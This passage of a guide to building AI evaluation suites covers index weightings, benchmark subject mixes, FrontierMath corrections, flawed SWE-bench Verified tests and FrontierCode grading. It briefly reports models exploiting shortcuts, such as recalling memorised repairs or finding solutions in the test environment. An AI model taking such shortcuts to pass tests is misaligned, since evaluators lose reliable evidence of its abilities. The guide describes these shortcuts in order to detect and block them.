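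A builder who wants to report on law and medicine still needs a list of fields, because ADeLe has no separate scale for either. Its demand scales are more useful as a second set of labels. If the law and medicine items all require a lot of knowledge and little reasoning, both domains are testing recall. The ADeLe Team also found that the initial choice of categories matters fairly little, provided researchers then check how well those categories predict results. That check is a more useful way to judge a list than asking whether it looks complete.

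### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index mixes these approaches. Version 5.0.1, current since November 2026, has four categories with a quarter of the weight each, and Artificial Analysis divides them among nine evaluations:

| Category | Evaluation | What the model does | Items | Share of index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Completes tasks from simulated business projects lasting several weeks | 91 | 15% |
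| | AutomationBench-AA | Carries out workflows across simulated business applications | 657 | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long professional documents | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes open-source software to a standard its maintainers would accept | 132 | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Does software, data and security tasks from a command line | 66 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Carries out research tasks from a command line | 70 | 15% |
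| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Solves research-level physics problems | 40 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Recalls facts on 42 topics without making answers up | 3,000 | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answers questions from a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam | 1,000 | 10% |

AA-Omniscience counts twice: accuracy makes up 10% of the index, and avoiding invented answers 5%.

No component of the index is devoted to law, medicine or pure mathematics. AA-Omniscience covers law and health among its topics, and Epoch AI lists both among the ten fields of GDP.pdf. Terminal-Bench-Science makes up 15% of the index, and 17 of its 70 tasks belong to the mathematical sciences, so those tasks account for about 3.6% of the index. Physics gets 10% from CritPt alone. Artificial Analysis also runs specialised tests, which it reports separately and does not count towards the index. They include Harvey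 LAB-AA, which has 120 tasks that involve producing legal documents, and HealthBench, which has 5,000 conversations about health. A clinic or law firm would learn more from those results than from the index.

Programming also plays a larger role than the category names suggest. Coding has 25% of the weight, but the model also works from a command line in Terminal-Bench-Science, runs code to produce its files in AA-Briefcase, and has a Python tool for CritPt. Together these evaluations make up 65% of the index. A model that codes poorly could therefore lose marks in three of the four categories, even if its knowledge of business or physics is sound.

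The equal quarters also don't come from data on how people use models, although Artificial Analysis intends the index to reflect real-world use. The choice of shares matters when the leading models have close scores. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5.0 in October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and GPT-6 Astra 57. Opus 5.5 led three of the nine evaluations, and five other models led the remaining six. Astra was ahead of Opus 5.5 on both science evaluations, so a larger share for science would have helped it. Mistral Large 4 is further down the ranking, with a total of 26. Raschka (2026) calculated its category scores and found that it got 40.6 for knowledge work but only 13.0 for science.

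### How the index changed during 2026

Artificial Analysis changed the composition five times between January and October 2026:

| Version | Main additions | Removed | Agents or knowledge work / coding / science / general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (January) | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 |
| 4.1 (June) | Harder versions of three agent tests | IFBench | 34 / 24 / 24 / 18 |
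| 4.2 (September) | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | GPQA Diamond | 30 / 20 / 20 / 30 |
| 4.3 (September) | AutomationBench-AA, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | τ³-Banking, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 30 / 20 / 20 / 30 |
| 5.0 (October) | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 |

Version 5.0.1 regraded the physics answers and left the shares alone.

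Saturation was the most common reason for removing a test. The three tests removed in January covered general knowledge, competition programming and competition mathematics. Top models had reached about 90% on MMLU-Pro and 97% on AIME 2025, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, whose founder, Andrew Ng, has invested in Artificial Analysis. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped IFBench, which tests instruction following, because it was saturated, and GPQA Diamond followed in September.

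The company also wanted tasks closer to paid work, so it raised the weight of agent tests in June. Its third reason was to stop developers gaming the index. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of evaluations with private questions or answers from 20% to 40%. That weight rose to 45% in version 4.3 and 60% in version 5.0. GDPval-AA, the company's version of the public GDPval tasks, made up 20% of the index in June, 10% in September and none by the end of October. The October announcement lists its removal without an explanation, but dropping a public test fits the move towards private ones.

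Removing saturated tests makes sense if the aim is to rank the leading models, but it also removes whole domains from the suite once models have mastered them. AIME 2025 was the last component devoted to mathematics, and without it a model gets no direct credit for excelling at competition mathematics. The index therefore measures performance on tasks that are still difficult for models more than their full range of abilities, so it is a poor basis for claims of breadth.

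Changes in an index's composition also mean that its scores can't be compared directly over time. At its maximum effort setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 53 points on version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index and 57 on version 5.0. Raschka therefore stores scores from different versions separately and records the date of each snapshot.

### What benchmark names conceal

Builders who choose benchmarks by name may get quite different shares from the ones they planned. Three of the best-known tests with a broad title or purpose divide their questions as follows:

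| Benchmark | Questions | Share of each subject |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | Chemistry 47%, physics 43%, biology 10% |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | Mathematics and physics 11% each; law and chemistry 9% each; engineering 8%; business, health, economics and psychology 7% each; biology 6%; philosophy 4%; history and computer science 3% each; other 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | Mathematics 41%, biology and medicine 11%, computer science and AI 10%, physics 9%, humanities and social science 9%, chemistry 7%, engineering 4%, other 9% |

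A suite that uses GPQA Diamond as its science test mostly tests physics and chemistry, since only 19 of the questions are about biology. On Humanity's Last Exam, a 10-point improvement in mathematics raises a model's overall score by 4.1 points, while the same improvement in engineering raises it by 0.4.

The tilt towards mathematics is common. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examined the benchmarks that developers cited when releasing models in 2025. Benchmarks whose makers claimed they tested general knowledge or reasoning mostly tested science, technology and especially mathematics. But the count depends on who labels the benchmarks. The paper classes GPQA Diamond as a test of mathematics, among other things, although none of the benchmark's questions has mathematics as its subject.

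*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* examines the problem on a much larger scale. It presents BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks with about 839,000 items in 10 languages, mainly English and Korean. A language model first converts each benchmark to a common format and uses its documentation to record the type of task, the answer format and whether the task needs tools. A smaller model, which the researchers trained for the purpose, then labels every item by subject (six broad subjects with 64 subdivisions), by skill (knowledge, reasoning or values) and by whether it concerns a particular culture. On validation items with known labels, the smaller model was right 87.1% of the time for subject, 96.7% for skill and 98.6% for culture.

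To see how well benchmarks match their descriptions, one of the researchers read each benchmark's documentation and noted the subjects it advertised. A second researcher did the same and agreed on 91.7% of the benchmarks. Of the English items, 65.1% fell outside the advertised subjects. For example, ToolBench tests the use of software tools, but some of its items require knowledge of past basketball teams. Labelling errors cannot explain most of the mismatch. If the 12.9% error rate held throughout and every error had wrongly placed an item outside the advertised subjects, the true figure would still be about 52%. However, the 65.1% figure pools all the items, so large benchmarks dominate it, and it does not mean that a typical benchmark is two-thirds off topic.

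*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* also found that benchmarks with similar names in different languages can cover different subjects. The English MMLU consists mostly of humanities and social science, whereas 76.1% of its Korean counterpart, KMMLU, is science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A model that does worse on KMMLU than on MMLU may therefore be weaker in Korean or in engineering.

The researchers then tested whether a benchmark's composition affects how models rank. They ran 15 models on 32,954 English items, taking up to 150 for each combination of category and answer format. Of the 105 possible pairs of models, 31 (29.5%) changed order between science and the art and sports category. A typical model's best and worst ranks across the subjects were five places apart. Overall scores hid much of this variation. Among pairs whose overall scores were within 5 points, the median gap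 was 1.24 points overall, but 4.70 points when the researchers measured the gap in each subject and averaged the results.

In a further experiment, the researchers drew 100 test sets of 1,000 items by each of four methods: at random, in fixed proportions by subject, in the proportions of MixEval, and in those of Chatbot Arena. A model's average accuracy in English varied by 3.39 points between methods, and by 4.95 points for the most affected model. The researchers also compared each model's rank under every pair of methods and found statistically significant differences in 53.3% of the 90 comparisons. With 100 draws per method, even a small shift in rank can be significant, and the researchers note that the overall order of the models could stay the same despite these shifts. The experiment is good evidence that a test's composition can reorder models with similar scores, but it gives no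 reason to think that a weak model will overtake a much stronger one.

The researchers also tried choosing a model for a legal chatbot. They selected English items that combined legal knowledge with reasoning and free-form answers, and compared the results with those from a general test set balanced by subject. Qwen3-Next-80B came first on the general set and Qwen3-30B, a smaller model from the same family, came second. On the legal set they swapped places, Gemma 3 12B entered the top five in fourth place, and Qwen3-32B dropped out. The choice of model therefore depends on the mix of items, although the comparison gives ranks without scores, so the gap between the top two may be small. Determining whether the legal set identifies the better chatbot would require results from actual use.

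All 15 models had downloadable weights and came from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Olmo families. None was at the frontier, so figures such as 29.5% may not hold for the leading models of late 2026. The researchers checked that their results could withstand labelling errors of up to 1.5%, but the actual error rate for subject labels was well above that. Version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index also supports the finding that the same model can rank differently on different mixes, since six different models led its nine evaluations.

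### Writing the plan before seeing scores

A written plan keeps the scores from influencing the choice of domains and shares. Suppose an insurer wants to choose between Models A and B to handle injury claims.

1. **State the target.** The insurer writes that the suite should show which model will make fewer errors in its claims department, working in English from documents that staff supply. This rules out a general claim about intelligence from the start.
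2. **List the domains.** Staff requests are the natural source here. The insurer then uses the other lists to look for gaps. A list of occupations might suggest tasks that staff have never thought of giving to a model, and a list of demands might reveal that every proposed item tests recall.
3. **Set the shares.** The insurer counts a month of requests and finds that 45% concern medical records, 35% law, 15% calculations and 5% small programs. It could give more weight to medicine if mistakes there cost more. Where no such figures exist, equal shares are defensible, but the plan should explain why the boundaries between domains lie where they do.
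4. **Record the exclusions.** The plan leaves out science, because claims staff do not do research, and handwritten notes, because another system transcribes them. Without a written reason, a reader cannot distinguish a deliberate exclusion from an oversight.
5. **Date the plan and give a copy to someone else.** This should happen before anyone runs the models. It is only partial protection, because the insurer may already know from published results that Model A is strong in mathematics. It helps if the people who set the shares have not followed those results.
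6. **Compare the items with the plan.** After choosing the tests, the insurer labels their items and checks the actual shares. It can correct a mismatch by giving each item the weight (planned share)/(actual share). If a plan allowed 10% for mathematics and the test was Humanity's Last Exam, each mathematics question would get a weight of 10/41, or 0.24, and every other question 90/59, or 1.53. Weighting cannot make up for a subject that has hardly any questions.
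7. **Decide how to replace tests.** When a test becomes saturated, its share should pass to a harder test in the same domain. If the insurer drops the domain instead, it should announce a new version of the suite and run some of the same models on both.

With the insurer's shares, Model A scores 0.45 × 48 + 0.35 × 50 + 0.15 × 92 + 0.05 × 90, or 57.4%, and Model B scores 68.9%. Model A led by two points under equal shares but now trails by more than 11. The insurer can justify its shares with a month of requests.

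## Choosing tests in mathematics and programming

Mathematics and programming make up a large part of most evaluation suites because a computer can mark the answers. A program can compare a number with the stored answer instantly, or run a set of software tests in minutes, and it applies the same standard every time. Marking a legal brief, by contrast, takes a lawyer's time, and two lawyers may disagree. Epoch AI's *AI in math* adds that the hardest mathematical problems extend to the limits of human knowledge, so test makers can keep raising the difficulty.

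A program can grade only what someone has written a check for. In mathematics, graders usually check only the final answer, so a model can get full marks for a lucky guess or a faulty argument. In programming, tests check how the code behaves on certain inputs, but not how it behaves on others, whether a person can read it, or whether it fits the rest of the project.

### Four kinds of mathematics test

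Final-answer contests are the easiest to mark. In AIME, an American school competition, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The essay *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that anyone who has seen enough similar AIME problems will almost always recognise the main idea, so the hard part is calculating correctly in about 12 minutes per problem. Leading models have nearly mastered this kind of test.

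Computational problems also end in a number or a formula, but a researcher may need days to find it. A complicated answer is hard to guess, but a model may still find it without knowing why it is right, for example by computing the first few cases and extending the pattern. The essayist helped choose problems for contests with numerical answers and found it surprisingly hard to make them creative, though it is possible in theory.

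Written proofs test the argument itself, which is what mathematicians publish. Marking them takes a lot of expert time because an expert has to follow every step. Using a judge model (a language model that grades other models' answers) saves that time, but the score then depends on whether the judge detects gaps in the argument.

Formal proofs remove that doubt. The model writes its proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks each step. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, and formalising a proof can take far more work than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an OpenAI model that settled a well-known conjecture about distances between points. The written proof ran to 18 pages and the Lean version to 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had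 formalised before. A model that finds a correct proof may therefore still fail a formal test. This burden is shrinking. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

### How FrontierMath works

FrontierMath, the best-known set of computational problems, contains 338 original problems by expert mathematicians. Tiers 1 to 3 have 295 problems, ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 has 43 research-level problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), 12 problems are public and scores normally refer to the private ones, 285 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 41 in Tier 4.

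A test run on one problem goes as follows:

1. The model receives the problem and the type of answer required, such as an integer or a symbolic expression.
2. It reasons in text and may run Python programs, each for up to 30 seconds.
3. It may use at most 1,000,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). Once it reaches 660,000, it has to submit an answer in its next message.
4. It submits a short Python function that returns the answer within 30 seconds.
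5. A correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong or missing answer earns 0.

The FrontierMath prompt includes an instruction to explain the reasoning before submitting an answer, but the explanation does not affect the score. FrontierMath therefore tests whether a model can reach correct answers to very hard questions, and gives only indirect evidence that the model can prove those answers correct.

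OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, so its models may have an advantage. Epoch AI withholds the other problems, which lets it compare models' results on the two groups. In Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 10 of the 20 that it could not. If a leak had helped the model, it would have solved a larger share of the problems OpenAI could see, unless the withheld problems happened to be much easier.

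### The 2026 correction

In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final figure was higher. When Epoch AI released version 2 on 12 June, it said that it had addressed errors in 42% of them, and its list of changes bears this out:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
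|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

If all these errors had made the stored answers wrong, a flawless model could have scored at most 58% on the original version. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), all models scored higher on the corrected version, but their ranking stayed similar. The faulty version therefore ranked the models reasonably well but was a poor measure of how much mathematics they could do.

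Answer keys for very hard problems are prone to errors because few people can check them. Expert authorship alone is therefore weak evidence that a key is right.

The correction also revealed how little room the test had left. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of that model in September 2026, gives these scores for the corrected Tier 4:

| Model | Score | Problems solved, out of 41 |
|---|---|---|
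| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 30 |

GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by four problems. If the two models were equally good and their results differed on exactly four problems, one or the other would solve all four by chance one time in eight.

### Separating models that can prove new theorems

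GPT-6 Astra also helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186, down from the previous best bound of 240. Questions with known answers are unlikely to distinguish between models at this level for long. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI argues that new reasoning tests must give up at least one of four convenient features of the old ones: they used only text, took little time, were easy to grade, and were easier for human experts than for models.

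Unsolved problems lack the last of these. FrontierMath: Open Problems is a collection of 50 problems that professional mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to solve. AI had solved three of them as of the 31 July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

FrontierMath Erdős tests models on unsolved problems and requires formal proofs. The problems come from the many hundreds posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose the most difficult and interesting ones still open in August 2026, and the benchmark states them as 68 conjectures in Lean. A model gets one attempt at each, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access but can search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. It solves a conjecture by submitting a proof or disproof that a separate checking program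 accepts.

In the first round, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. Two older OpenAI models and two versions of Claude Fable solved none. The test therefore left plenty of room to measure better models, but it could not rank the four that solved none, and a lead of two problems could easily be luck.

Epoch AI made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different setups, and the model solved three more problems. Each solution to those three cost between $363 and $1,384, so the $300 limit would have excluded all of them. The model disproved one conjecture in all six attempts but solved two others in only one attempt in three. Leading models that can solve the same problems may still differ in how often they succeed and at what cost.

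Tests of this kind become outdated quickly. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved by 29 October, many of them in a set of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Those proofs may be in the training data of later models. Epoch AI's remedy is to drop every conjecture solved before a model's training data ends and to compare all models on the rest. This keeps the comparison fair, but leaves fewer conjectures to test on as more are solved.

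### Five kinds of programming test

Programming tests differ mainly in how much of a programmer's job they include:

| Kind | Example | What a pass establishes | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short functions | HumanEval | The function gives the right outputs on the test inputs | Whether the model can work in a larger program |
| Contest problems | LiveCodeBench | The program solves a fully stated puzzle | Vague requests and existing code |
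| Repository repairs | SWE-bench Verified | The project's tests pass after the change | Poor design, unreadable code, needless changes |
| Terminal tasks | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | The finished work passes its tests | Whether the model can infer what nobody spelled out |
| Mergeable changes | FrontierCode 2.0 | The change works and meets the maintainers' main requirements | Mistakes by the judge model, and problems that appear only later |

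A repository is a project's collection of code, and its maintainers decide which changes to merge, that is, to accept into it.

In one task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, the model has to build a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The instructions list the features to include and those to leave out, and require a speed-up of at least 5,000 times on certain test cases. Hidden tests then check correctness and speed. Such a task demands ingenuity, but Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) points out that the model doesn't have to infer anything about what the user wants. In OpenAI's September comparison, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Fable 5.1 55.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 19.1%.

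Test makers can also set larger tasks. MirrorCode, which Epoch AI built with the evaluation organisation METR, requires models to rebuild real programs from scratch, some with tens of thousands of lines of code. The best model scored 56% as of the 8 July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 repair tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI released it in August 2024 as a human-checked subset of an earlier benchmark, chosen to exclude impossible tasks, and model developers then made it a standard part of their announcements. In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*.

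The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. It examined the problems that models often failed, about 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of these had flawed tests that rejected working repairs. Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026) reports that in 35.5% of the 138 audited tasks, the tests required particular function names that were not in the instructions. In another 18.8%, they checked for unrelated features.

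These percentages apply only to the audited tasks. OpenAI picked the ones that models often failed, so the share of flawed tasks is probably lower in the rest of the set. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, so at least 16% of all 500 are flawed.

The audit also found contamination. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus and Gemini each reproduced exact repairs from the original projects, which suggests that the repairs were in their training data.

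Later scores make the two faults look worse together. R&D World (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5 had reached 95.5% by June 2026. If the flawed tests rejected every repair that a model could write from the instructions alone, a model using only those instructions could score at most about 84%. A model can exceed that by guessing the expected names, perhaps from the project's naming conventions, or by remembering the original repair. Readers cannot tell from the score which explanation is right.

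Many benchmarks besides SWE-bench Verified contain faulty tasks. For *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major faults in 14.1% of programming tasks and 13.2% of mathematics tasks, the lowest rates of the nine domains. Most of the major faults in mathematics were in the wording of the question. Removing faulty tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed how some models ranked.

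The agent's rates are approximate. It found 14 of 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had repaired independently, and some of its other findings were probably false alarms.

### FrontierCode 2.0

Even with perfect tests, SWE-bench Verified would have had another limitation, because a project may reject code that works. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by METR in which models with high scores on such benchmarks often wrote fixes that maintainers would not accept. Lu and Pan's employer, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode to measure whether a maintainer would merge a model's change.

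More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. The instructions are short, as they would be for a human contributor. The developers also wrote the grading criteria, which use several kinds of check:

- Ordinary tests establish whether the change works, and commands check that the project still builds and follows its formatting rules.
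- If a valid solution uses different names or wording from those the tests expect, a language model adapts the tests before they run. This avoids the main fault that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.
- The grader runs the tests that the model wrote on the original, faulty code. They have to fail there, since a test that passes on faulty code has not detected the fault.
- Limits on files and changed lines catch unnecessary changes.
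- A judge model assesses qualities such as readability against a written criterion.

Some criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would refuse any change that failed one. A solution that fails a blocker scores zero. Any other solution scores the weighted share of all the criteria that it meets. Suppose that a task has two blockers worth 3 points each and four lesser criteria worth 1 point each. Suppose also that Model A meets everything except one blocker, and Model B meets both blockers but only one of the lesser criteria. Both earn 7 of the 10 points, but Model A scores 0% and Model B scores 70%.

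One task in the first version asked for a single function to handle all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the rest directly. The output was identical, so the solution would have passed a test of the program's behaviour. But it failed a blocker, because if the maintainers later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go there.

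In version 2.0, released in October 2026, the reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average than in version 1.1. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that a careful programmer would infer. For example, if the instructions describe a bug in one place and the same bug exists in similar code nearby, the model has to fix both.

Cognition published these scores, using each model's best setting for reasoning effort:

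| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. The scores of the eight models in the table span 11 points on the old version and 28 on version 2.0, which therefore separates the models much better, although the top two remain close.

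The main reason for caution is that outsiders cannot inspect the evidence. Cognition keeps the tasks secret to prevent contamination. Its own analysis is the source of its claim that the first version wrongly accepted 81% fewer solutions than SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Cognition also sells a product in the field it is measuring.

### Harness, tools and computing budget

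A programming score measures a model together with its harness and safeguards. Epoch AI's scaffold comparison showed that the harness, the software that operates the model, can move a score by more than ten points. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, with different safeguards. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* explains that Fable 5 has conservative safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 lacks some of them in areas such as cybersecurity and is reserved for selected partners. In the scores that R&D World compiled, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were almost level on SWE-bench Pro, at 80.3% and 80.0%, but Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Since the underlying model is the same, the most likely cause of the 3.7-point difference is that Fable 5's safeguards interfered with some tasks, though chance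 may have contributed.

Instructions can also affect scores. When OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode 1.1, it added a message telling the model to follow the project's conventions, avoid unrelated changes and aim for "clean, mergeable code". OpenAI says it did not optimise the message for the benchmark, and the message resembles the one in OpenAI's coding product. But the benchmark is meant to test whether a model infers these standards without being told. A suite should either give every model the same message or state that it compares finished products.

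Extra attempts and longer reasoning also raise scores. On SRE-Bench, where models work out what a program does without seeing its source code, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Lu and colleagues ran each model five times at every available effort setting and published its best average. Because averages vary by chance, the highest of several tends to be slightly too high, and more so for models with more settings. A test builder can avoid this by fixing the setting in advance or by giving every model the same cost limit.

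An evaluator who gives every model the same limits must still decide how high to set them. Epoch AI's MirrorCode leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt, which shows what a model can do when cost hardly matters. A company that would spend a few dollars on a repair needs a test with a much lower limit, and the models may rank differently under it.

### Criteria for choosing a test

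A builder can judge a candidate test on its room to improve, its answer key, its resistance to shortcuts and its number of items. The following table gives the standard error for a single run at the best score mentioned above, treating each item as simply right or wrong:

| Test | Items | Best score | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | 41 | 97.6% | 2.4 |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | 3% | 2.0 |
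| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 95.5% | 0.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 57.9% | 6.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 49.1% | 4.4 |

The models being compared should score well away from both 0% and 100% on the chosen test. The strongest models now score too close to 100% on FrontierMath Tier 4, but it could still be useful for comparing weaker ones. Scores on FrontierMath Erdős are too close to 0%. FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench 4.0 suit current frontier models best.

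To check that the stored answers are correct, the builder should have experts solve a sample of items without seeing those answers. The sample should include items that strong models pass as well as items they fail, because an audit of failures alone, like OpenAI's, finds tests that reject good work but misses tests that accept bad work.

**Resistance to shortcuts.** Keeping test items private helps, but models may still find answers in the test environment. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes two repairs to that benchmark: hiding the project's history, which could reveal the solution, and blocking access to GitHub, which hosts the original code. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark of that name allows ordinary internet use but gives zero to runs in which a model consulted a source containing the solution. Evaluators should also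 read a sample of the models' working, since no list of blocked sites is complete. Testing models on new or altered items provides a further check.

When two models score near 50%, a test needs about 770 items for a 5-point gap between them to be statistically significant, assuming the items are independent and each model attempts them once. None of the tests in the table is that large. At $300 per attempt, 770 items would cost about $231,000 per model. Comparing the models item by item reduces the number needed, because both attempt the same easy and hard items. Repeated runs help less, because they reduce the effect of luck in each attempt but do not add new items.

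The items also have to be distinct. FrontierMath Erdős includes three conjectures about one question, how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart share a colour. Each gives a different number, so proving any one would settle all three.

SWE-bench Verified has the most items and the smallest standard error in the table, but OpenAI abandoned it. A builder should therefore check a test's answer key and look for shortcuts before counting its items. If the tests that pass these checks are small, the builder can use two from the same domain. For example, FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench 4.0 together provide 198 tasks and cover different parts of a programmer's work.

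## Choosing tests in science, law and medicine

Much of the work in science, law and medicine has no single correct answer. A program can check a number or run code, but it cannot determine whether a legal memo would protect a client or whether a parent got good medical advice. Evaluators either narrow a task until it has an answer key, as examiners do, or give the model the open-ended task and grade the result against a rubric.

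### What answer keys and rubrics leave out

An examiner can describe a patient with chest pain in a paragraph of findings and list four possible diagnoses, and a program can mark the answer instantly. But the examiner has already picked out the relevant findings, so the question doesn't test whether the model would ask about a recent long flight, which makes a blood clot more likely. It also doesn't test how the model would explain the danger to the patient. The examiner also has to leave out cases on which good doctors disagree.

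A rubric preserves more of the task. A doctor lists what a good reply should do, such as telling the patient to call an ambulance, and a person or a judge model decides whether the reply does each thing. This costs more, and it misses whatever the doctor did not foresee, such as a reply that meets every criterion but also recommends a dangerous drug. Long replies also have an advantage, because the more a reply mentions, the more criteria it is likely to meet.

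The evaluator then has to decide how the criteria add up. An answer that meets 9 of 10 equally weighted criteria scores 90% if the score is the share of criteria met. Under an all-pass rule, which gives credit only for meeting every criterion, it scores 0. Suppose that Models A and B each write ten memos, with ten criteria per memo:

| | Criteria met | Average score | All-pass score |
|---|---|---|---|
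| Model A | 9 of 10 on every memo | 90% | 0% |
| Model B | All 10 on six memos, 5 of 10 on the other four | 80% | 60% |

A lawyer who checks every memo would probably prefer Model A, whose memos each need one repair. If the memos go out unchecked, Model B at least gets six of them right. FrontierCode's blockers are a compromise between the two rules, since only failing an essential criterion reduces the score to zero.

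A score means little if experts cannot agree on whether an answer meets a criterion. A builder can test this by having two experts grade the same answers separately. Suppose each expert passes 80 answers out of 100, and they give the same verdict on 80. Two graders who each passed 80% of answers at random would be expected to agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement. The criteria probably need rewriting before anyone uses them to compare models.

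### Science tests of recall, reasoning and analysis

The main science tests range from multiple-choice questions to whole research tasks:

| Test | Items | What the model submits | What the test mainly measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | One of four options | Advanced knowledge, with some reasoning |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | An option or a short answer | Specialist recall and reasoning, mixed together |
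| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | An option or a short answer | Specialist recall and reasoning, scored separately |
| CritPt v2 | 70 | A number, a formula or a Python function | Reasoning through research-level physics |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 70 | The results of a research task done from a command line | Analysis: handling data, choosing methods, running code |

GPQA Diamond owes its reputation to careful checking. Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023), who built the larger set it comes from, reported that experts in the relevant field answered 65% of that set correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, even with full use of the web and an average of over half an hour per question. The Diamond subset keeps questions that both expert checkers got right and most of the people from other fields got wrong. It is also one of the few tests that many developers report, which makes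 it useful for comparing older models. Baack and colleagues counted 231 benchmarks in the model announcements of 2025 and found that 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements. The leading models of late 2026, however, score too high for GPQA Diamond to separate them.

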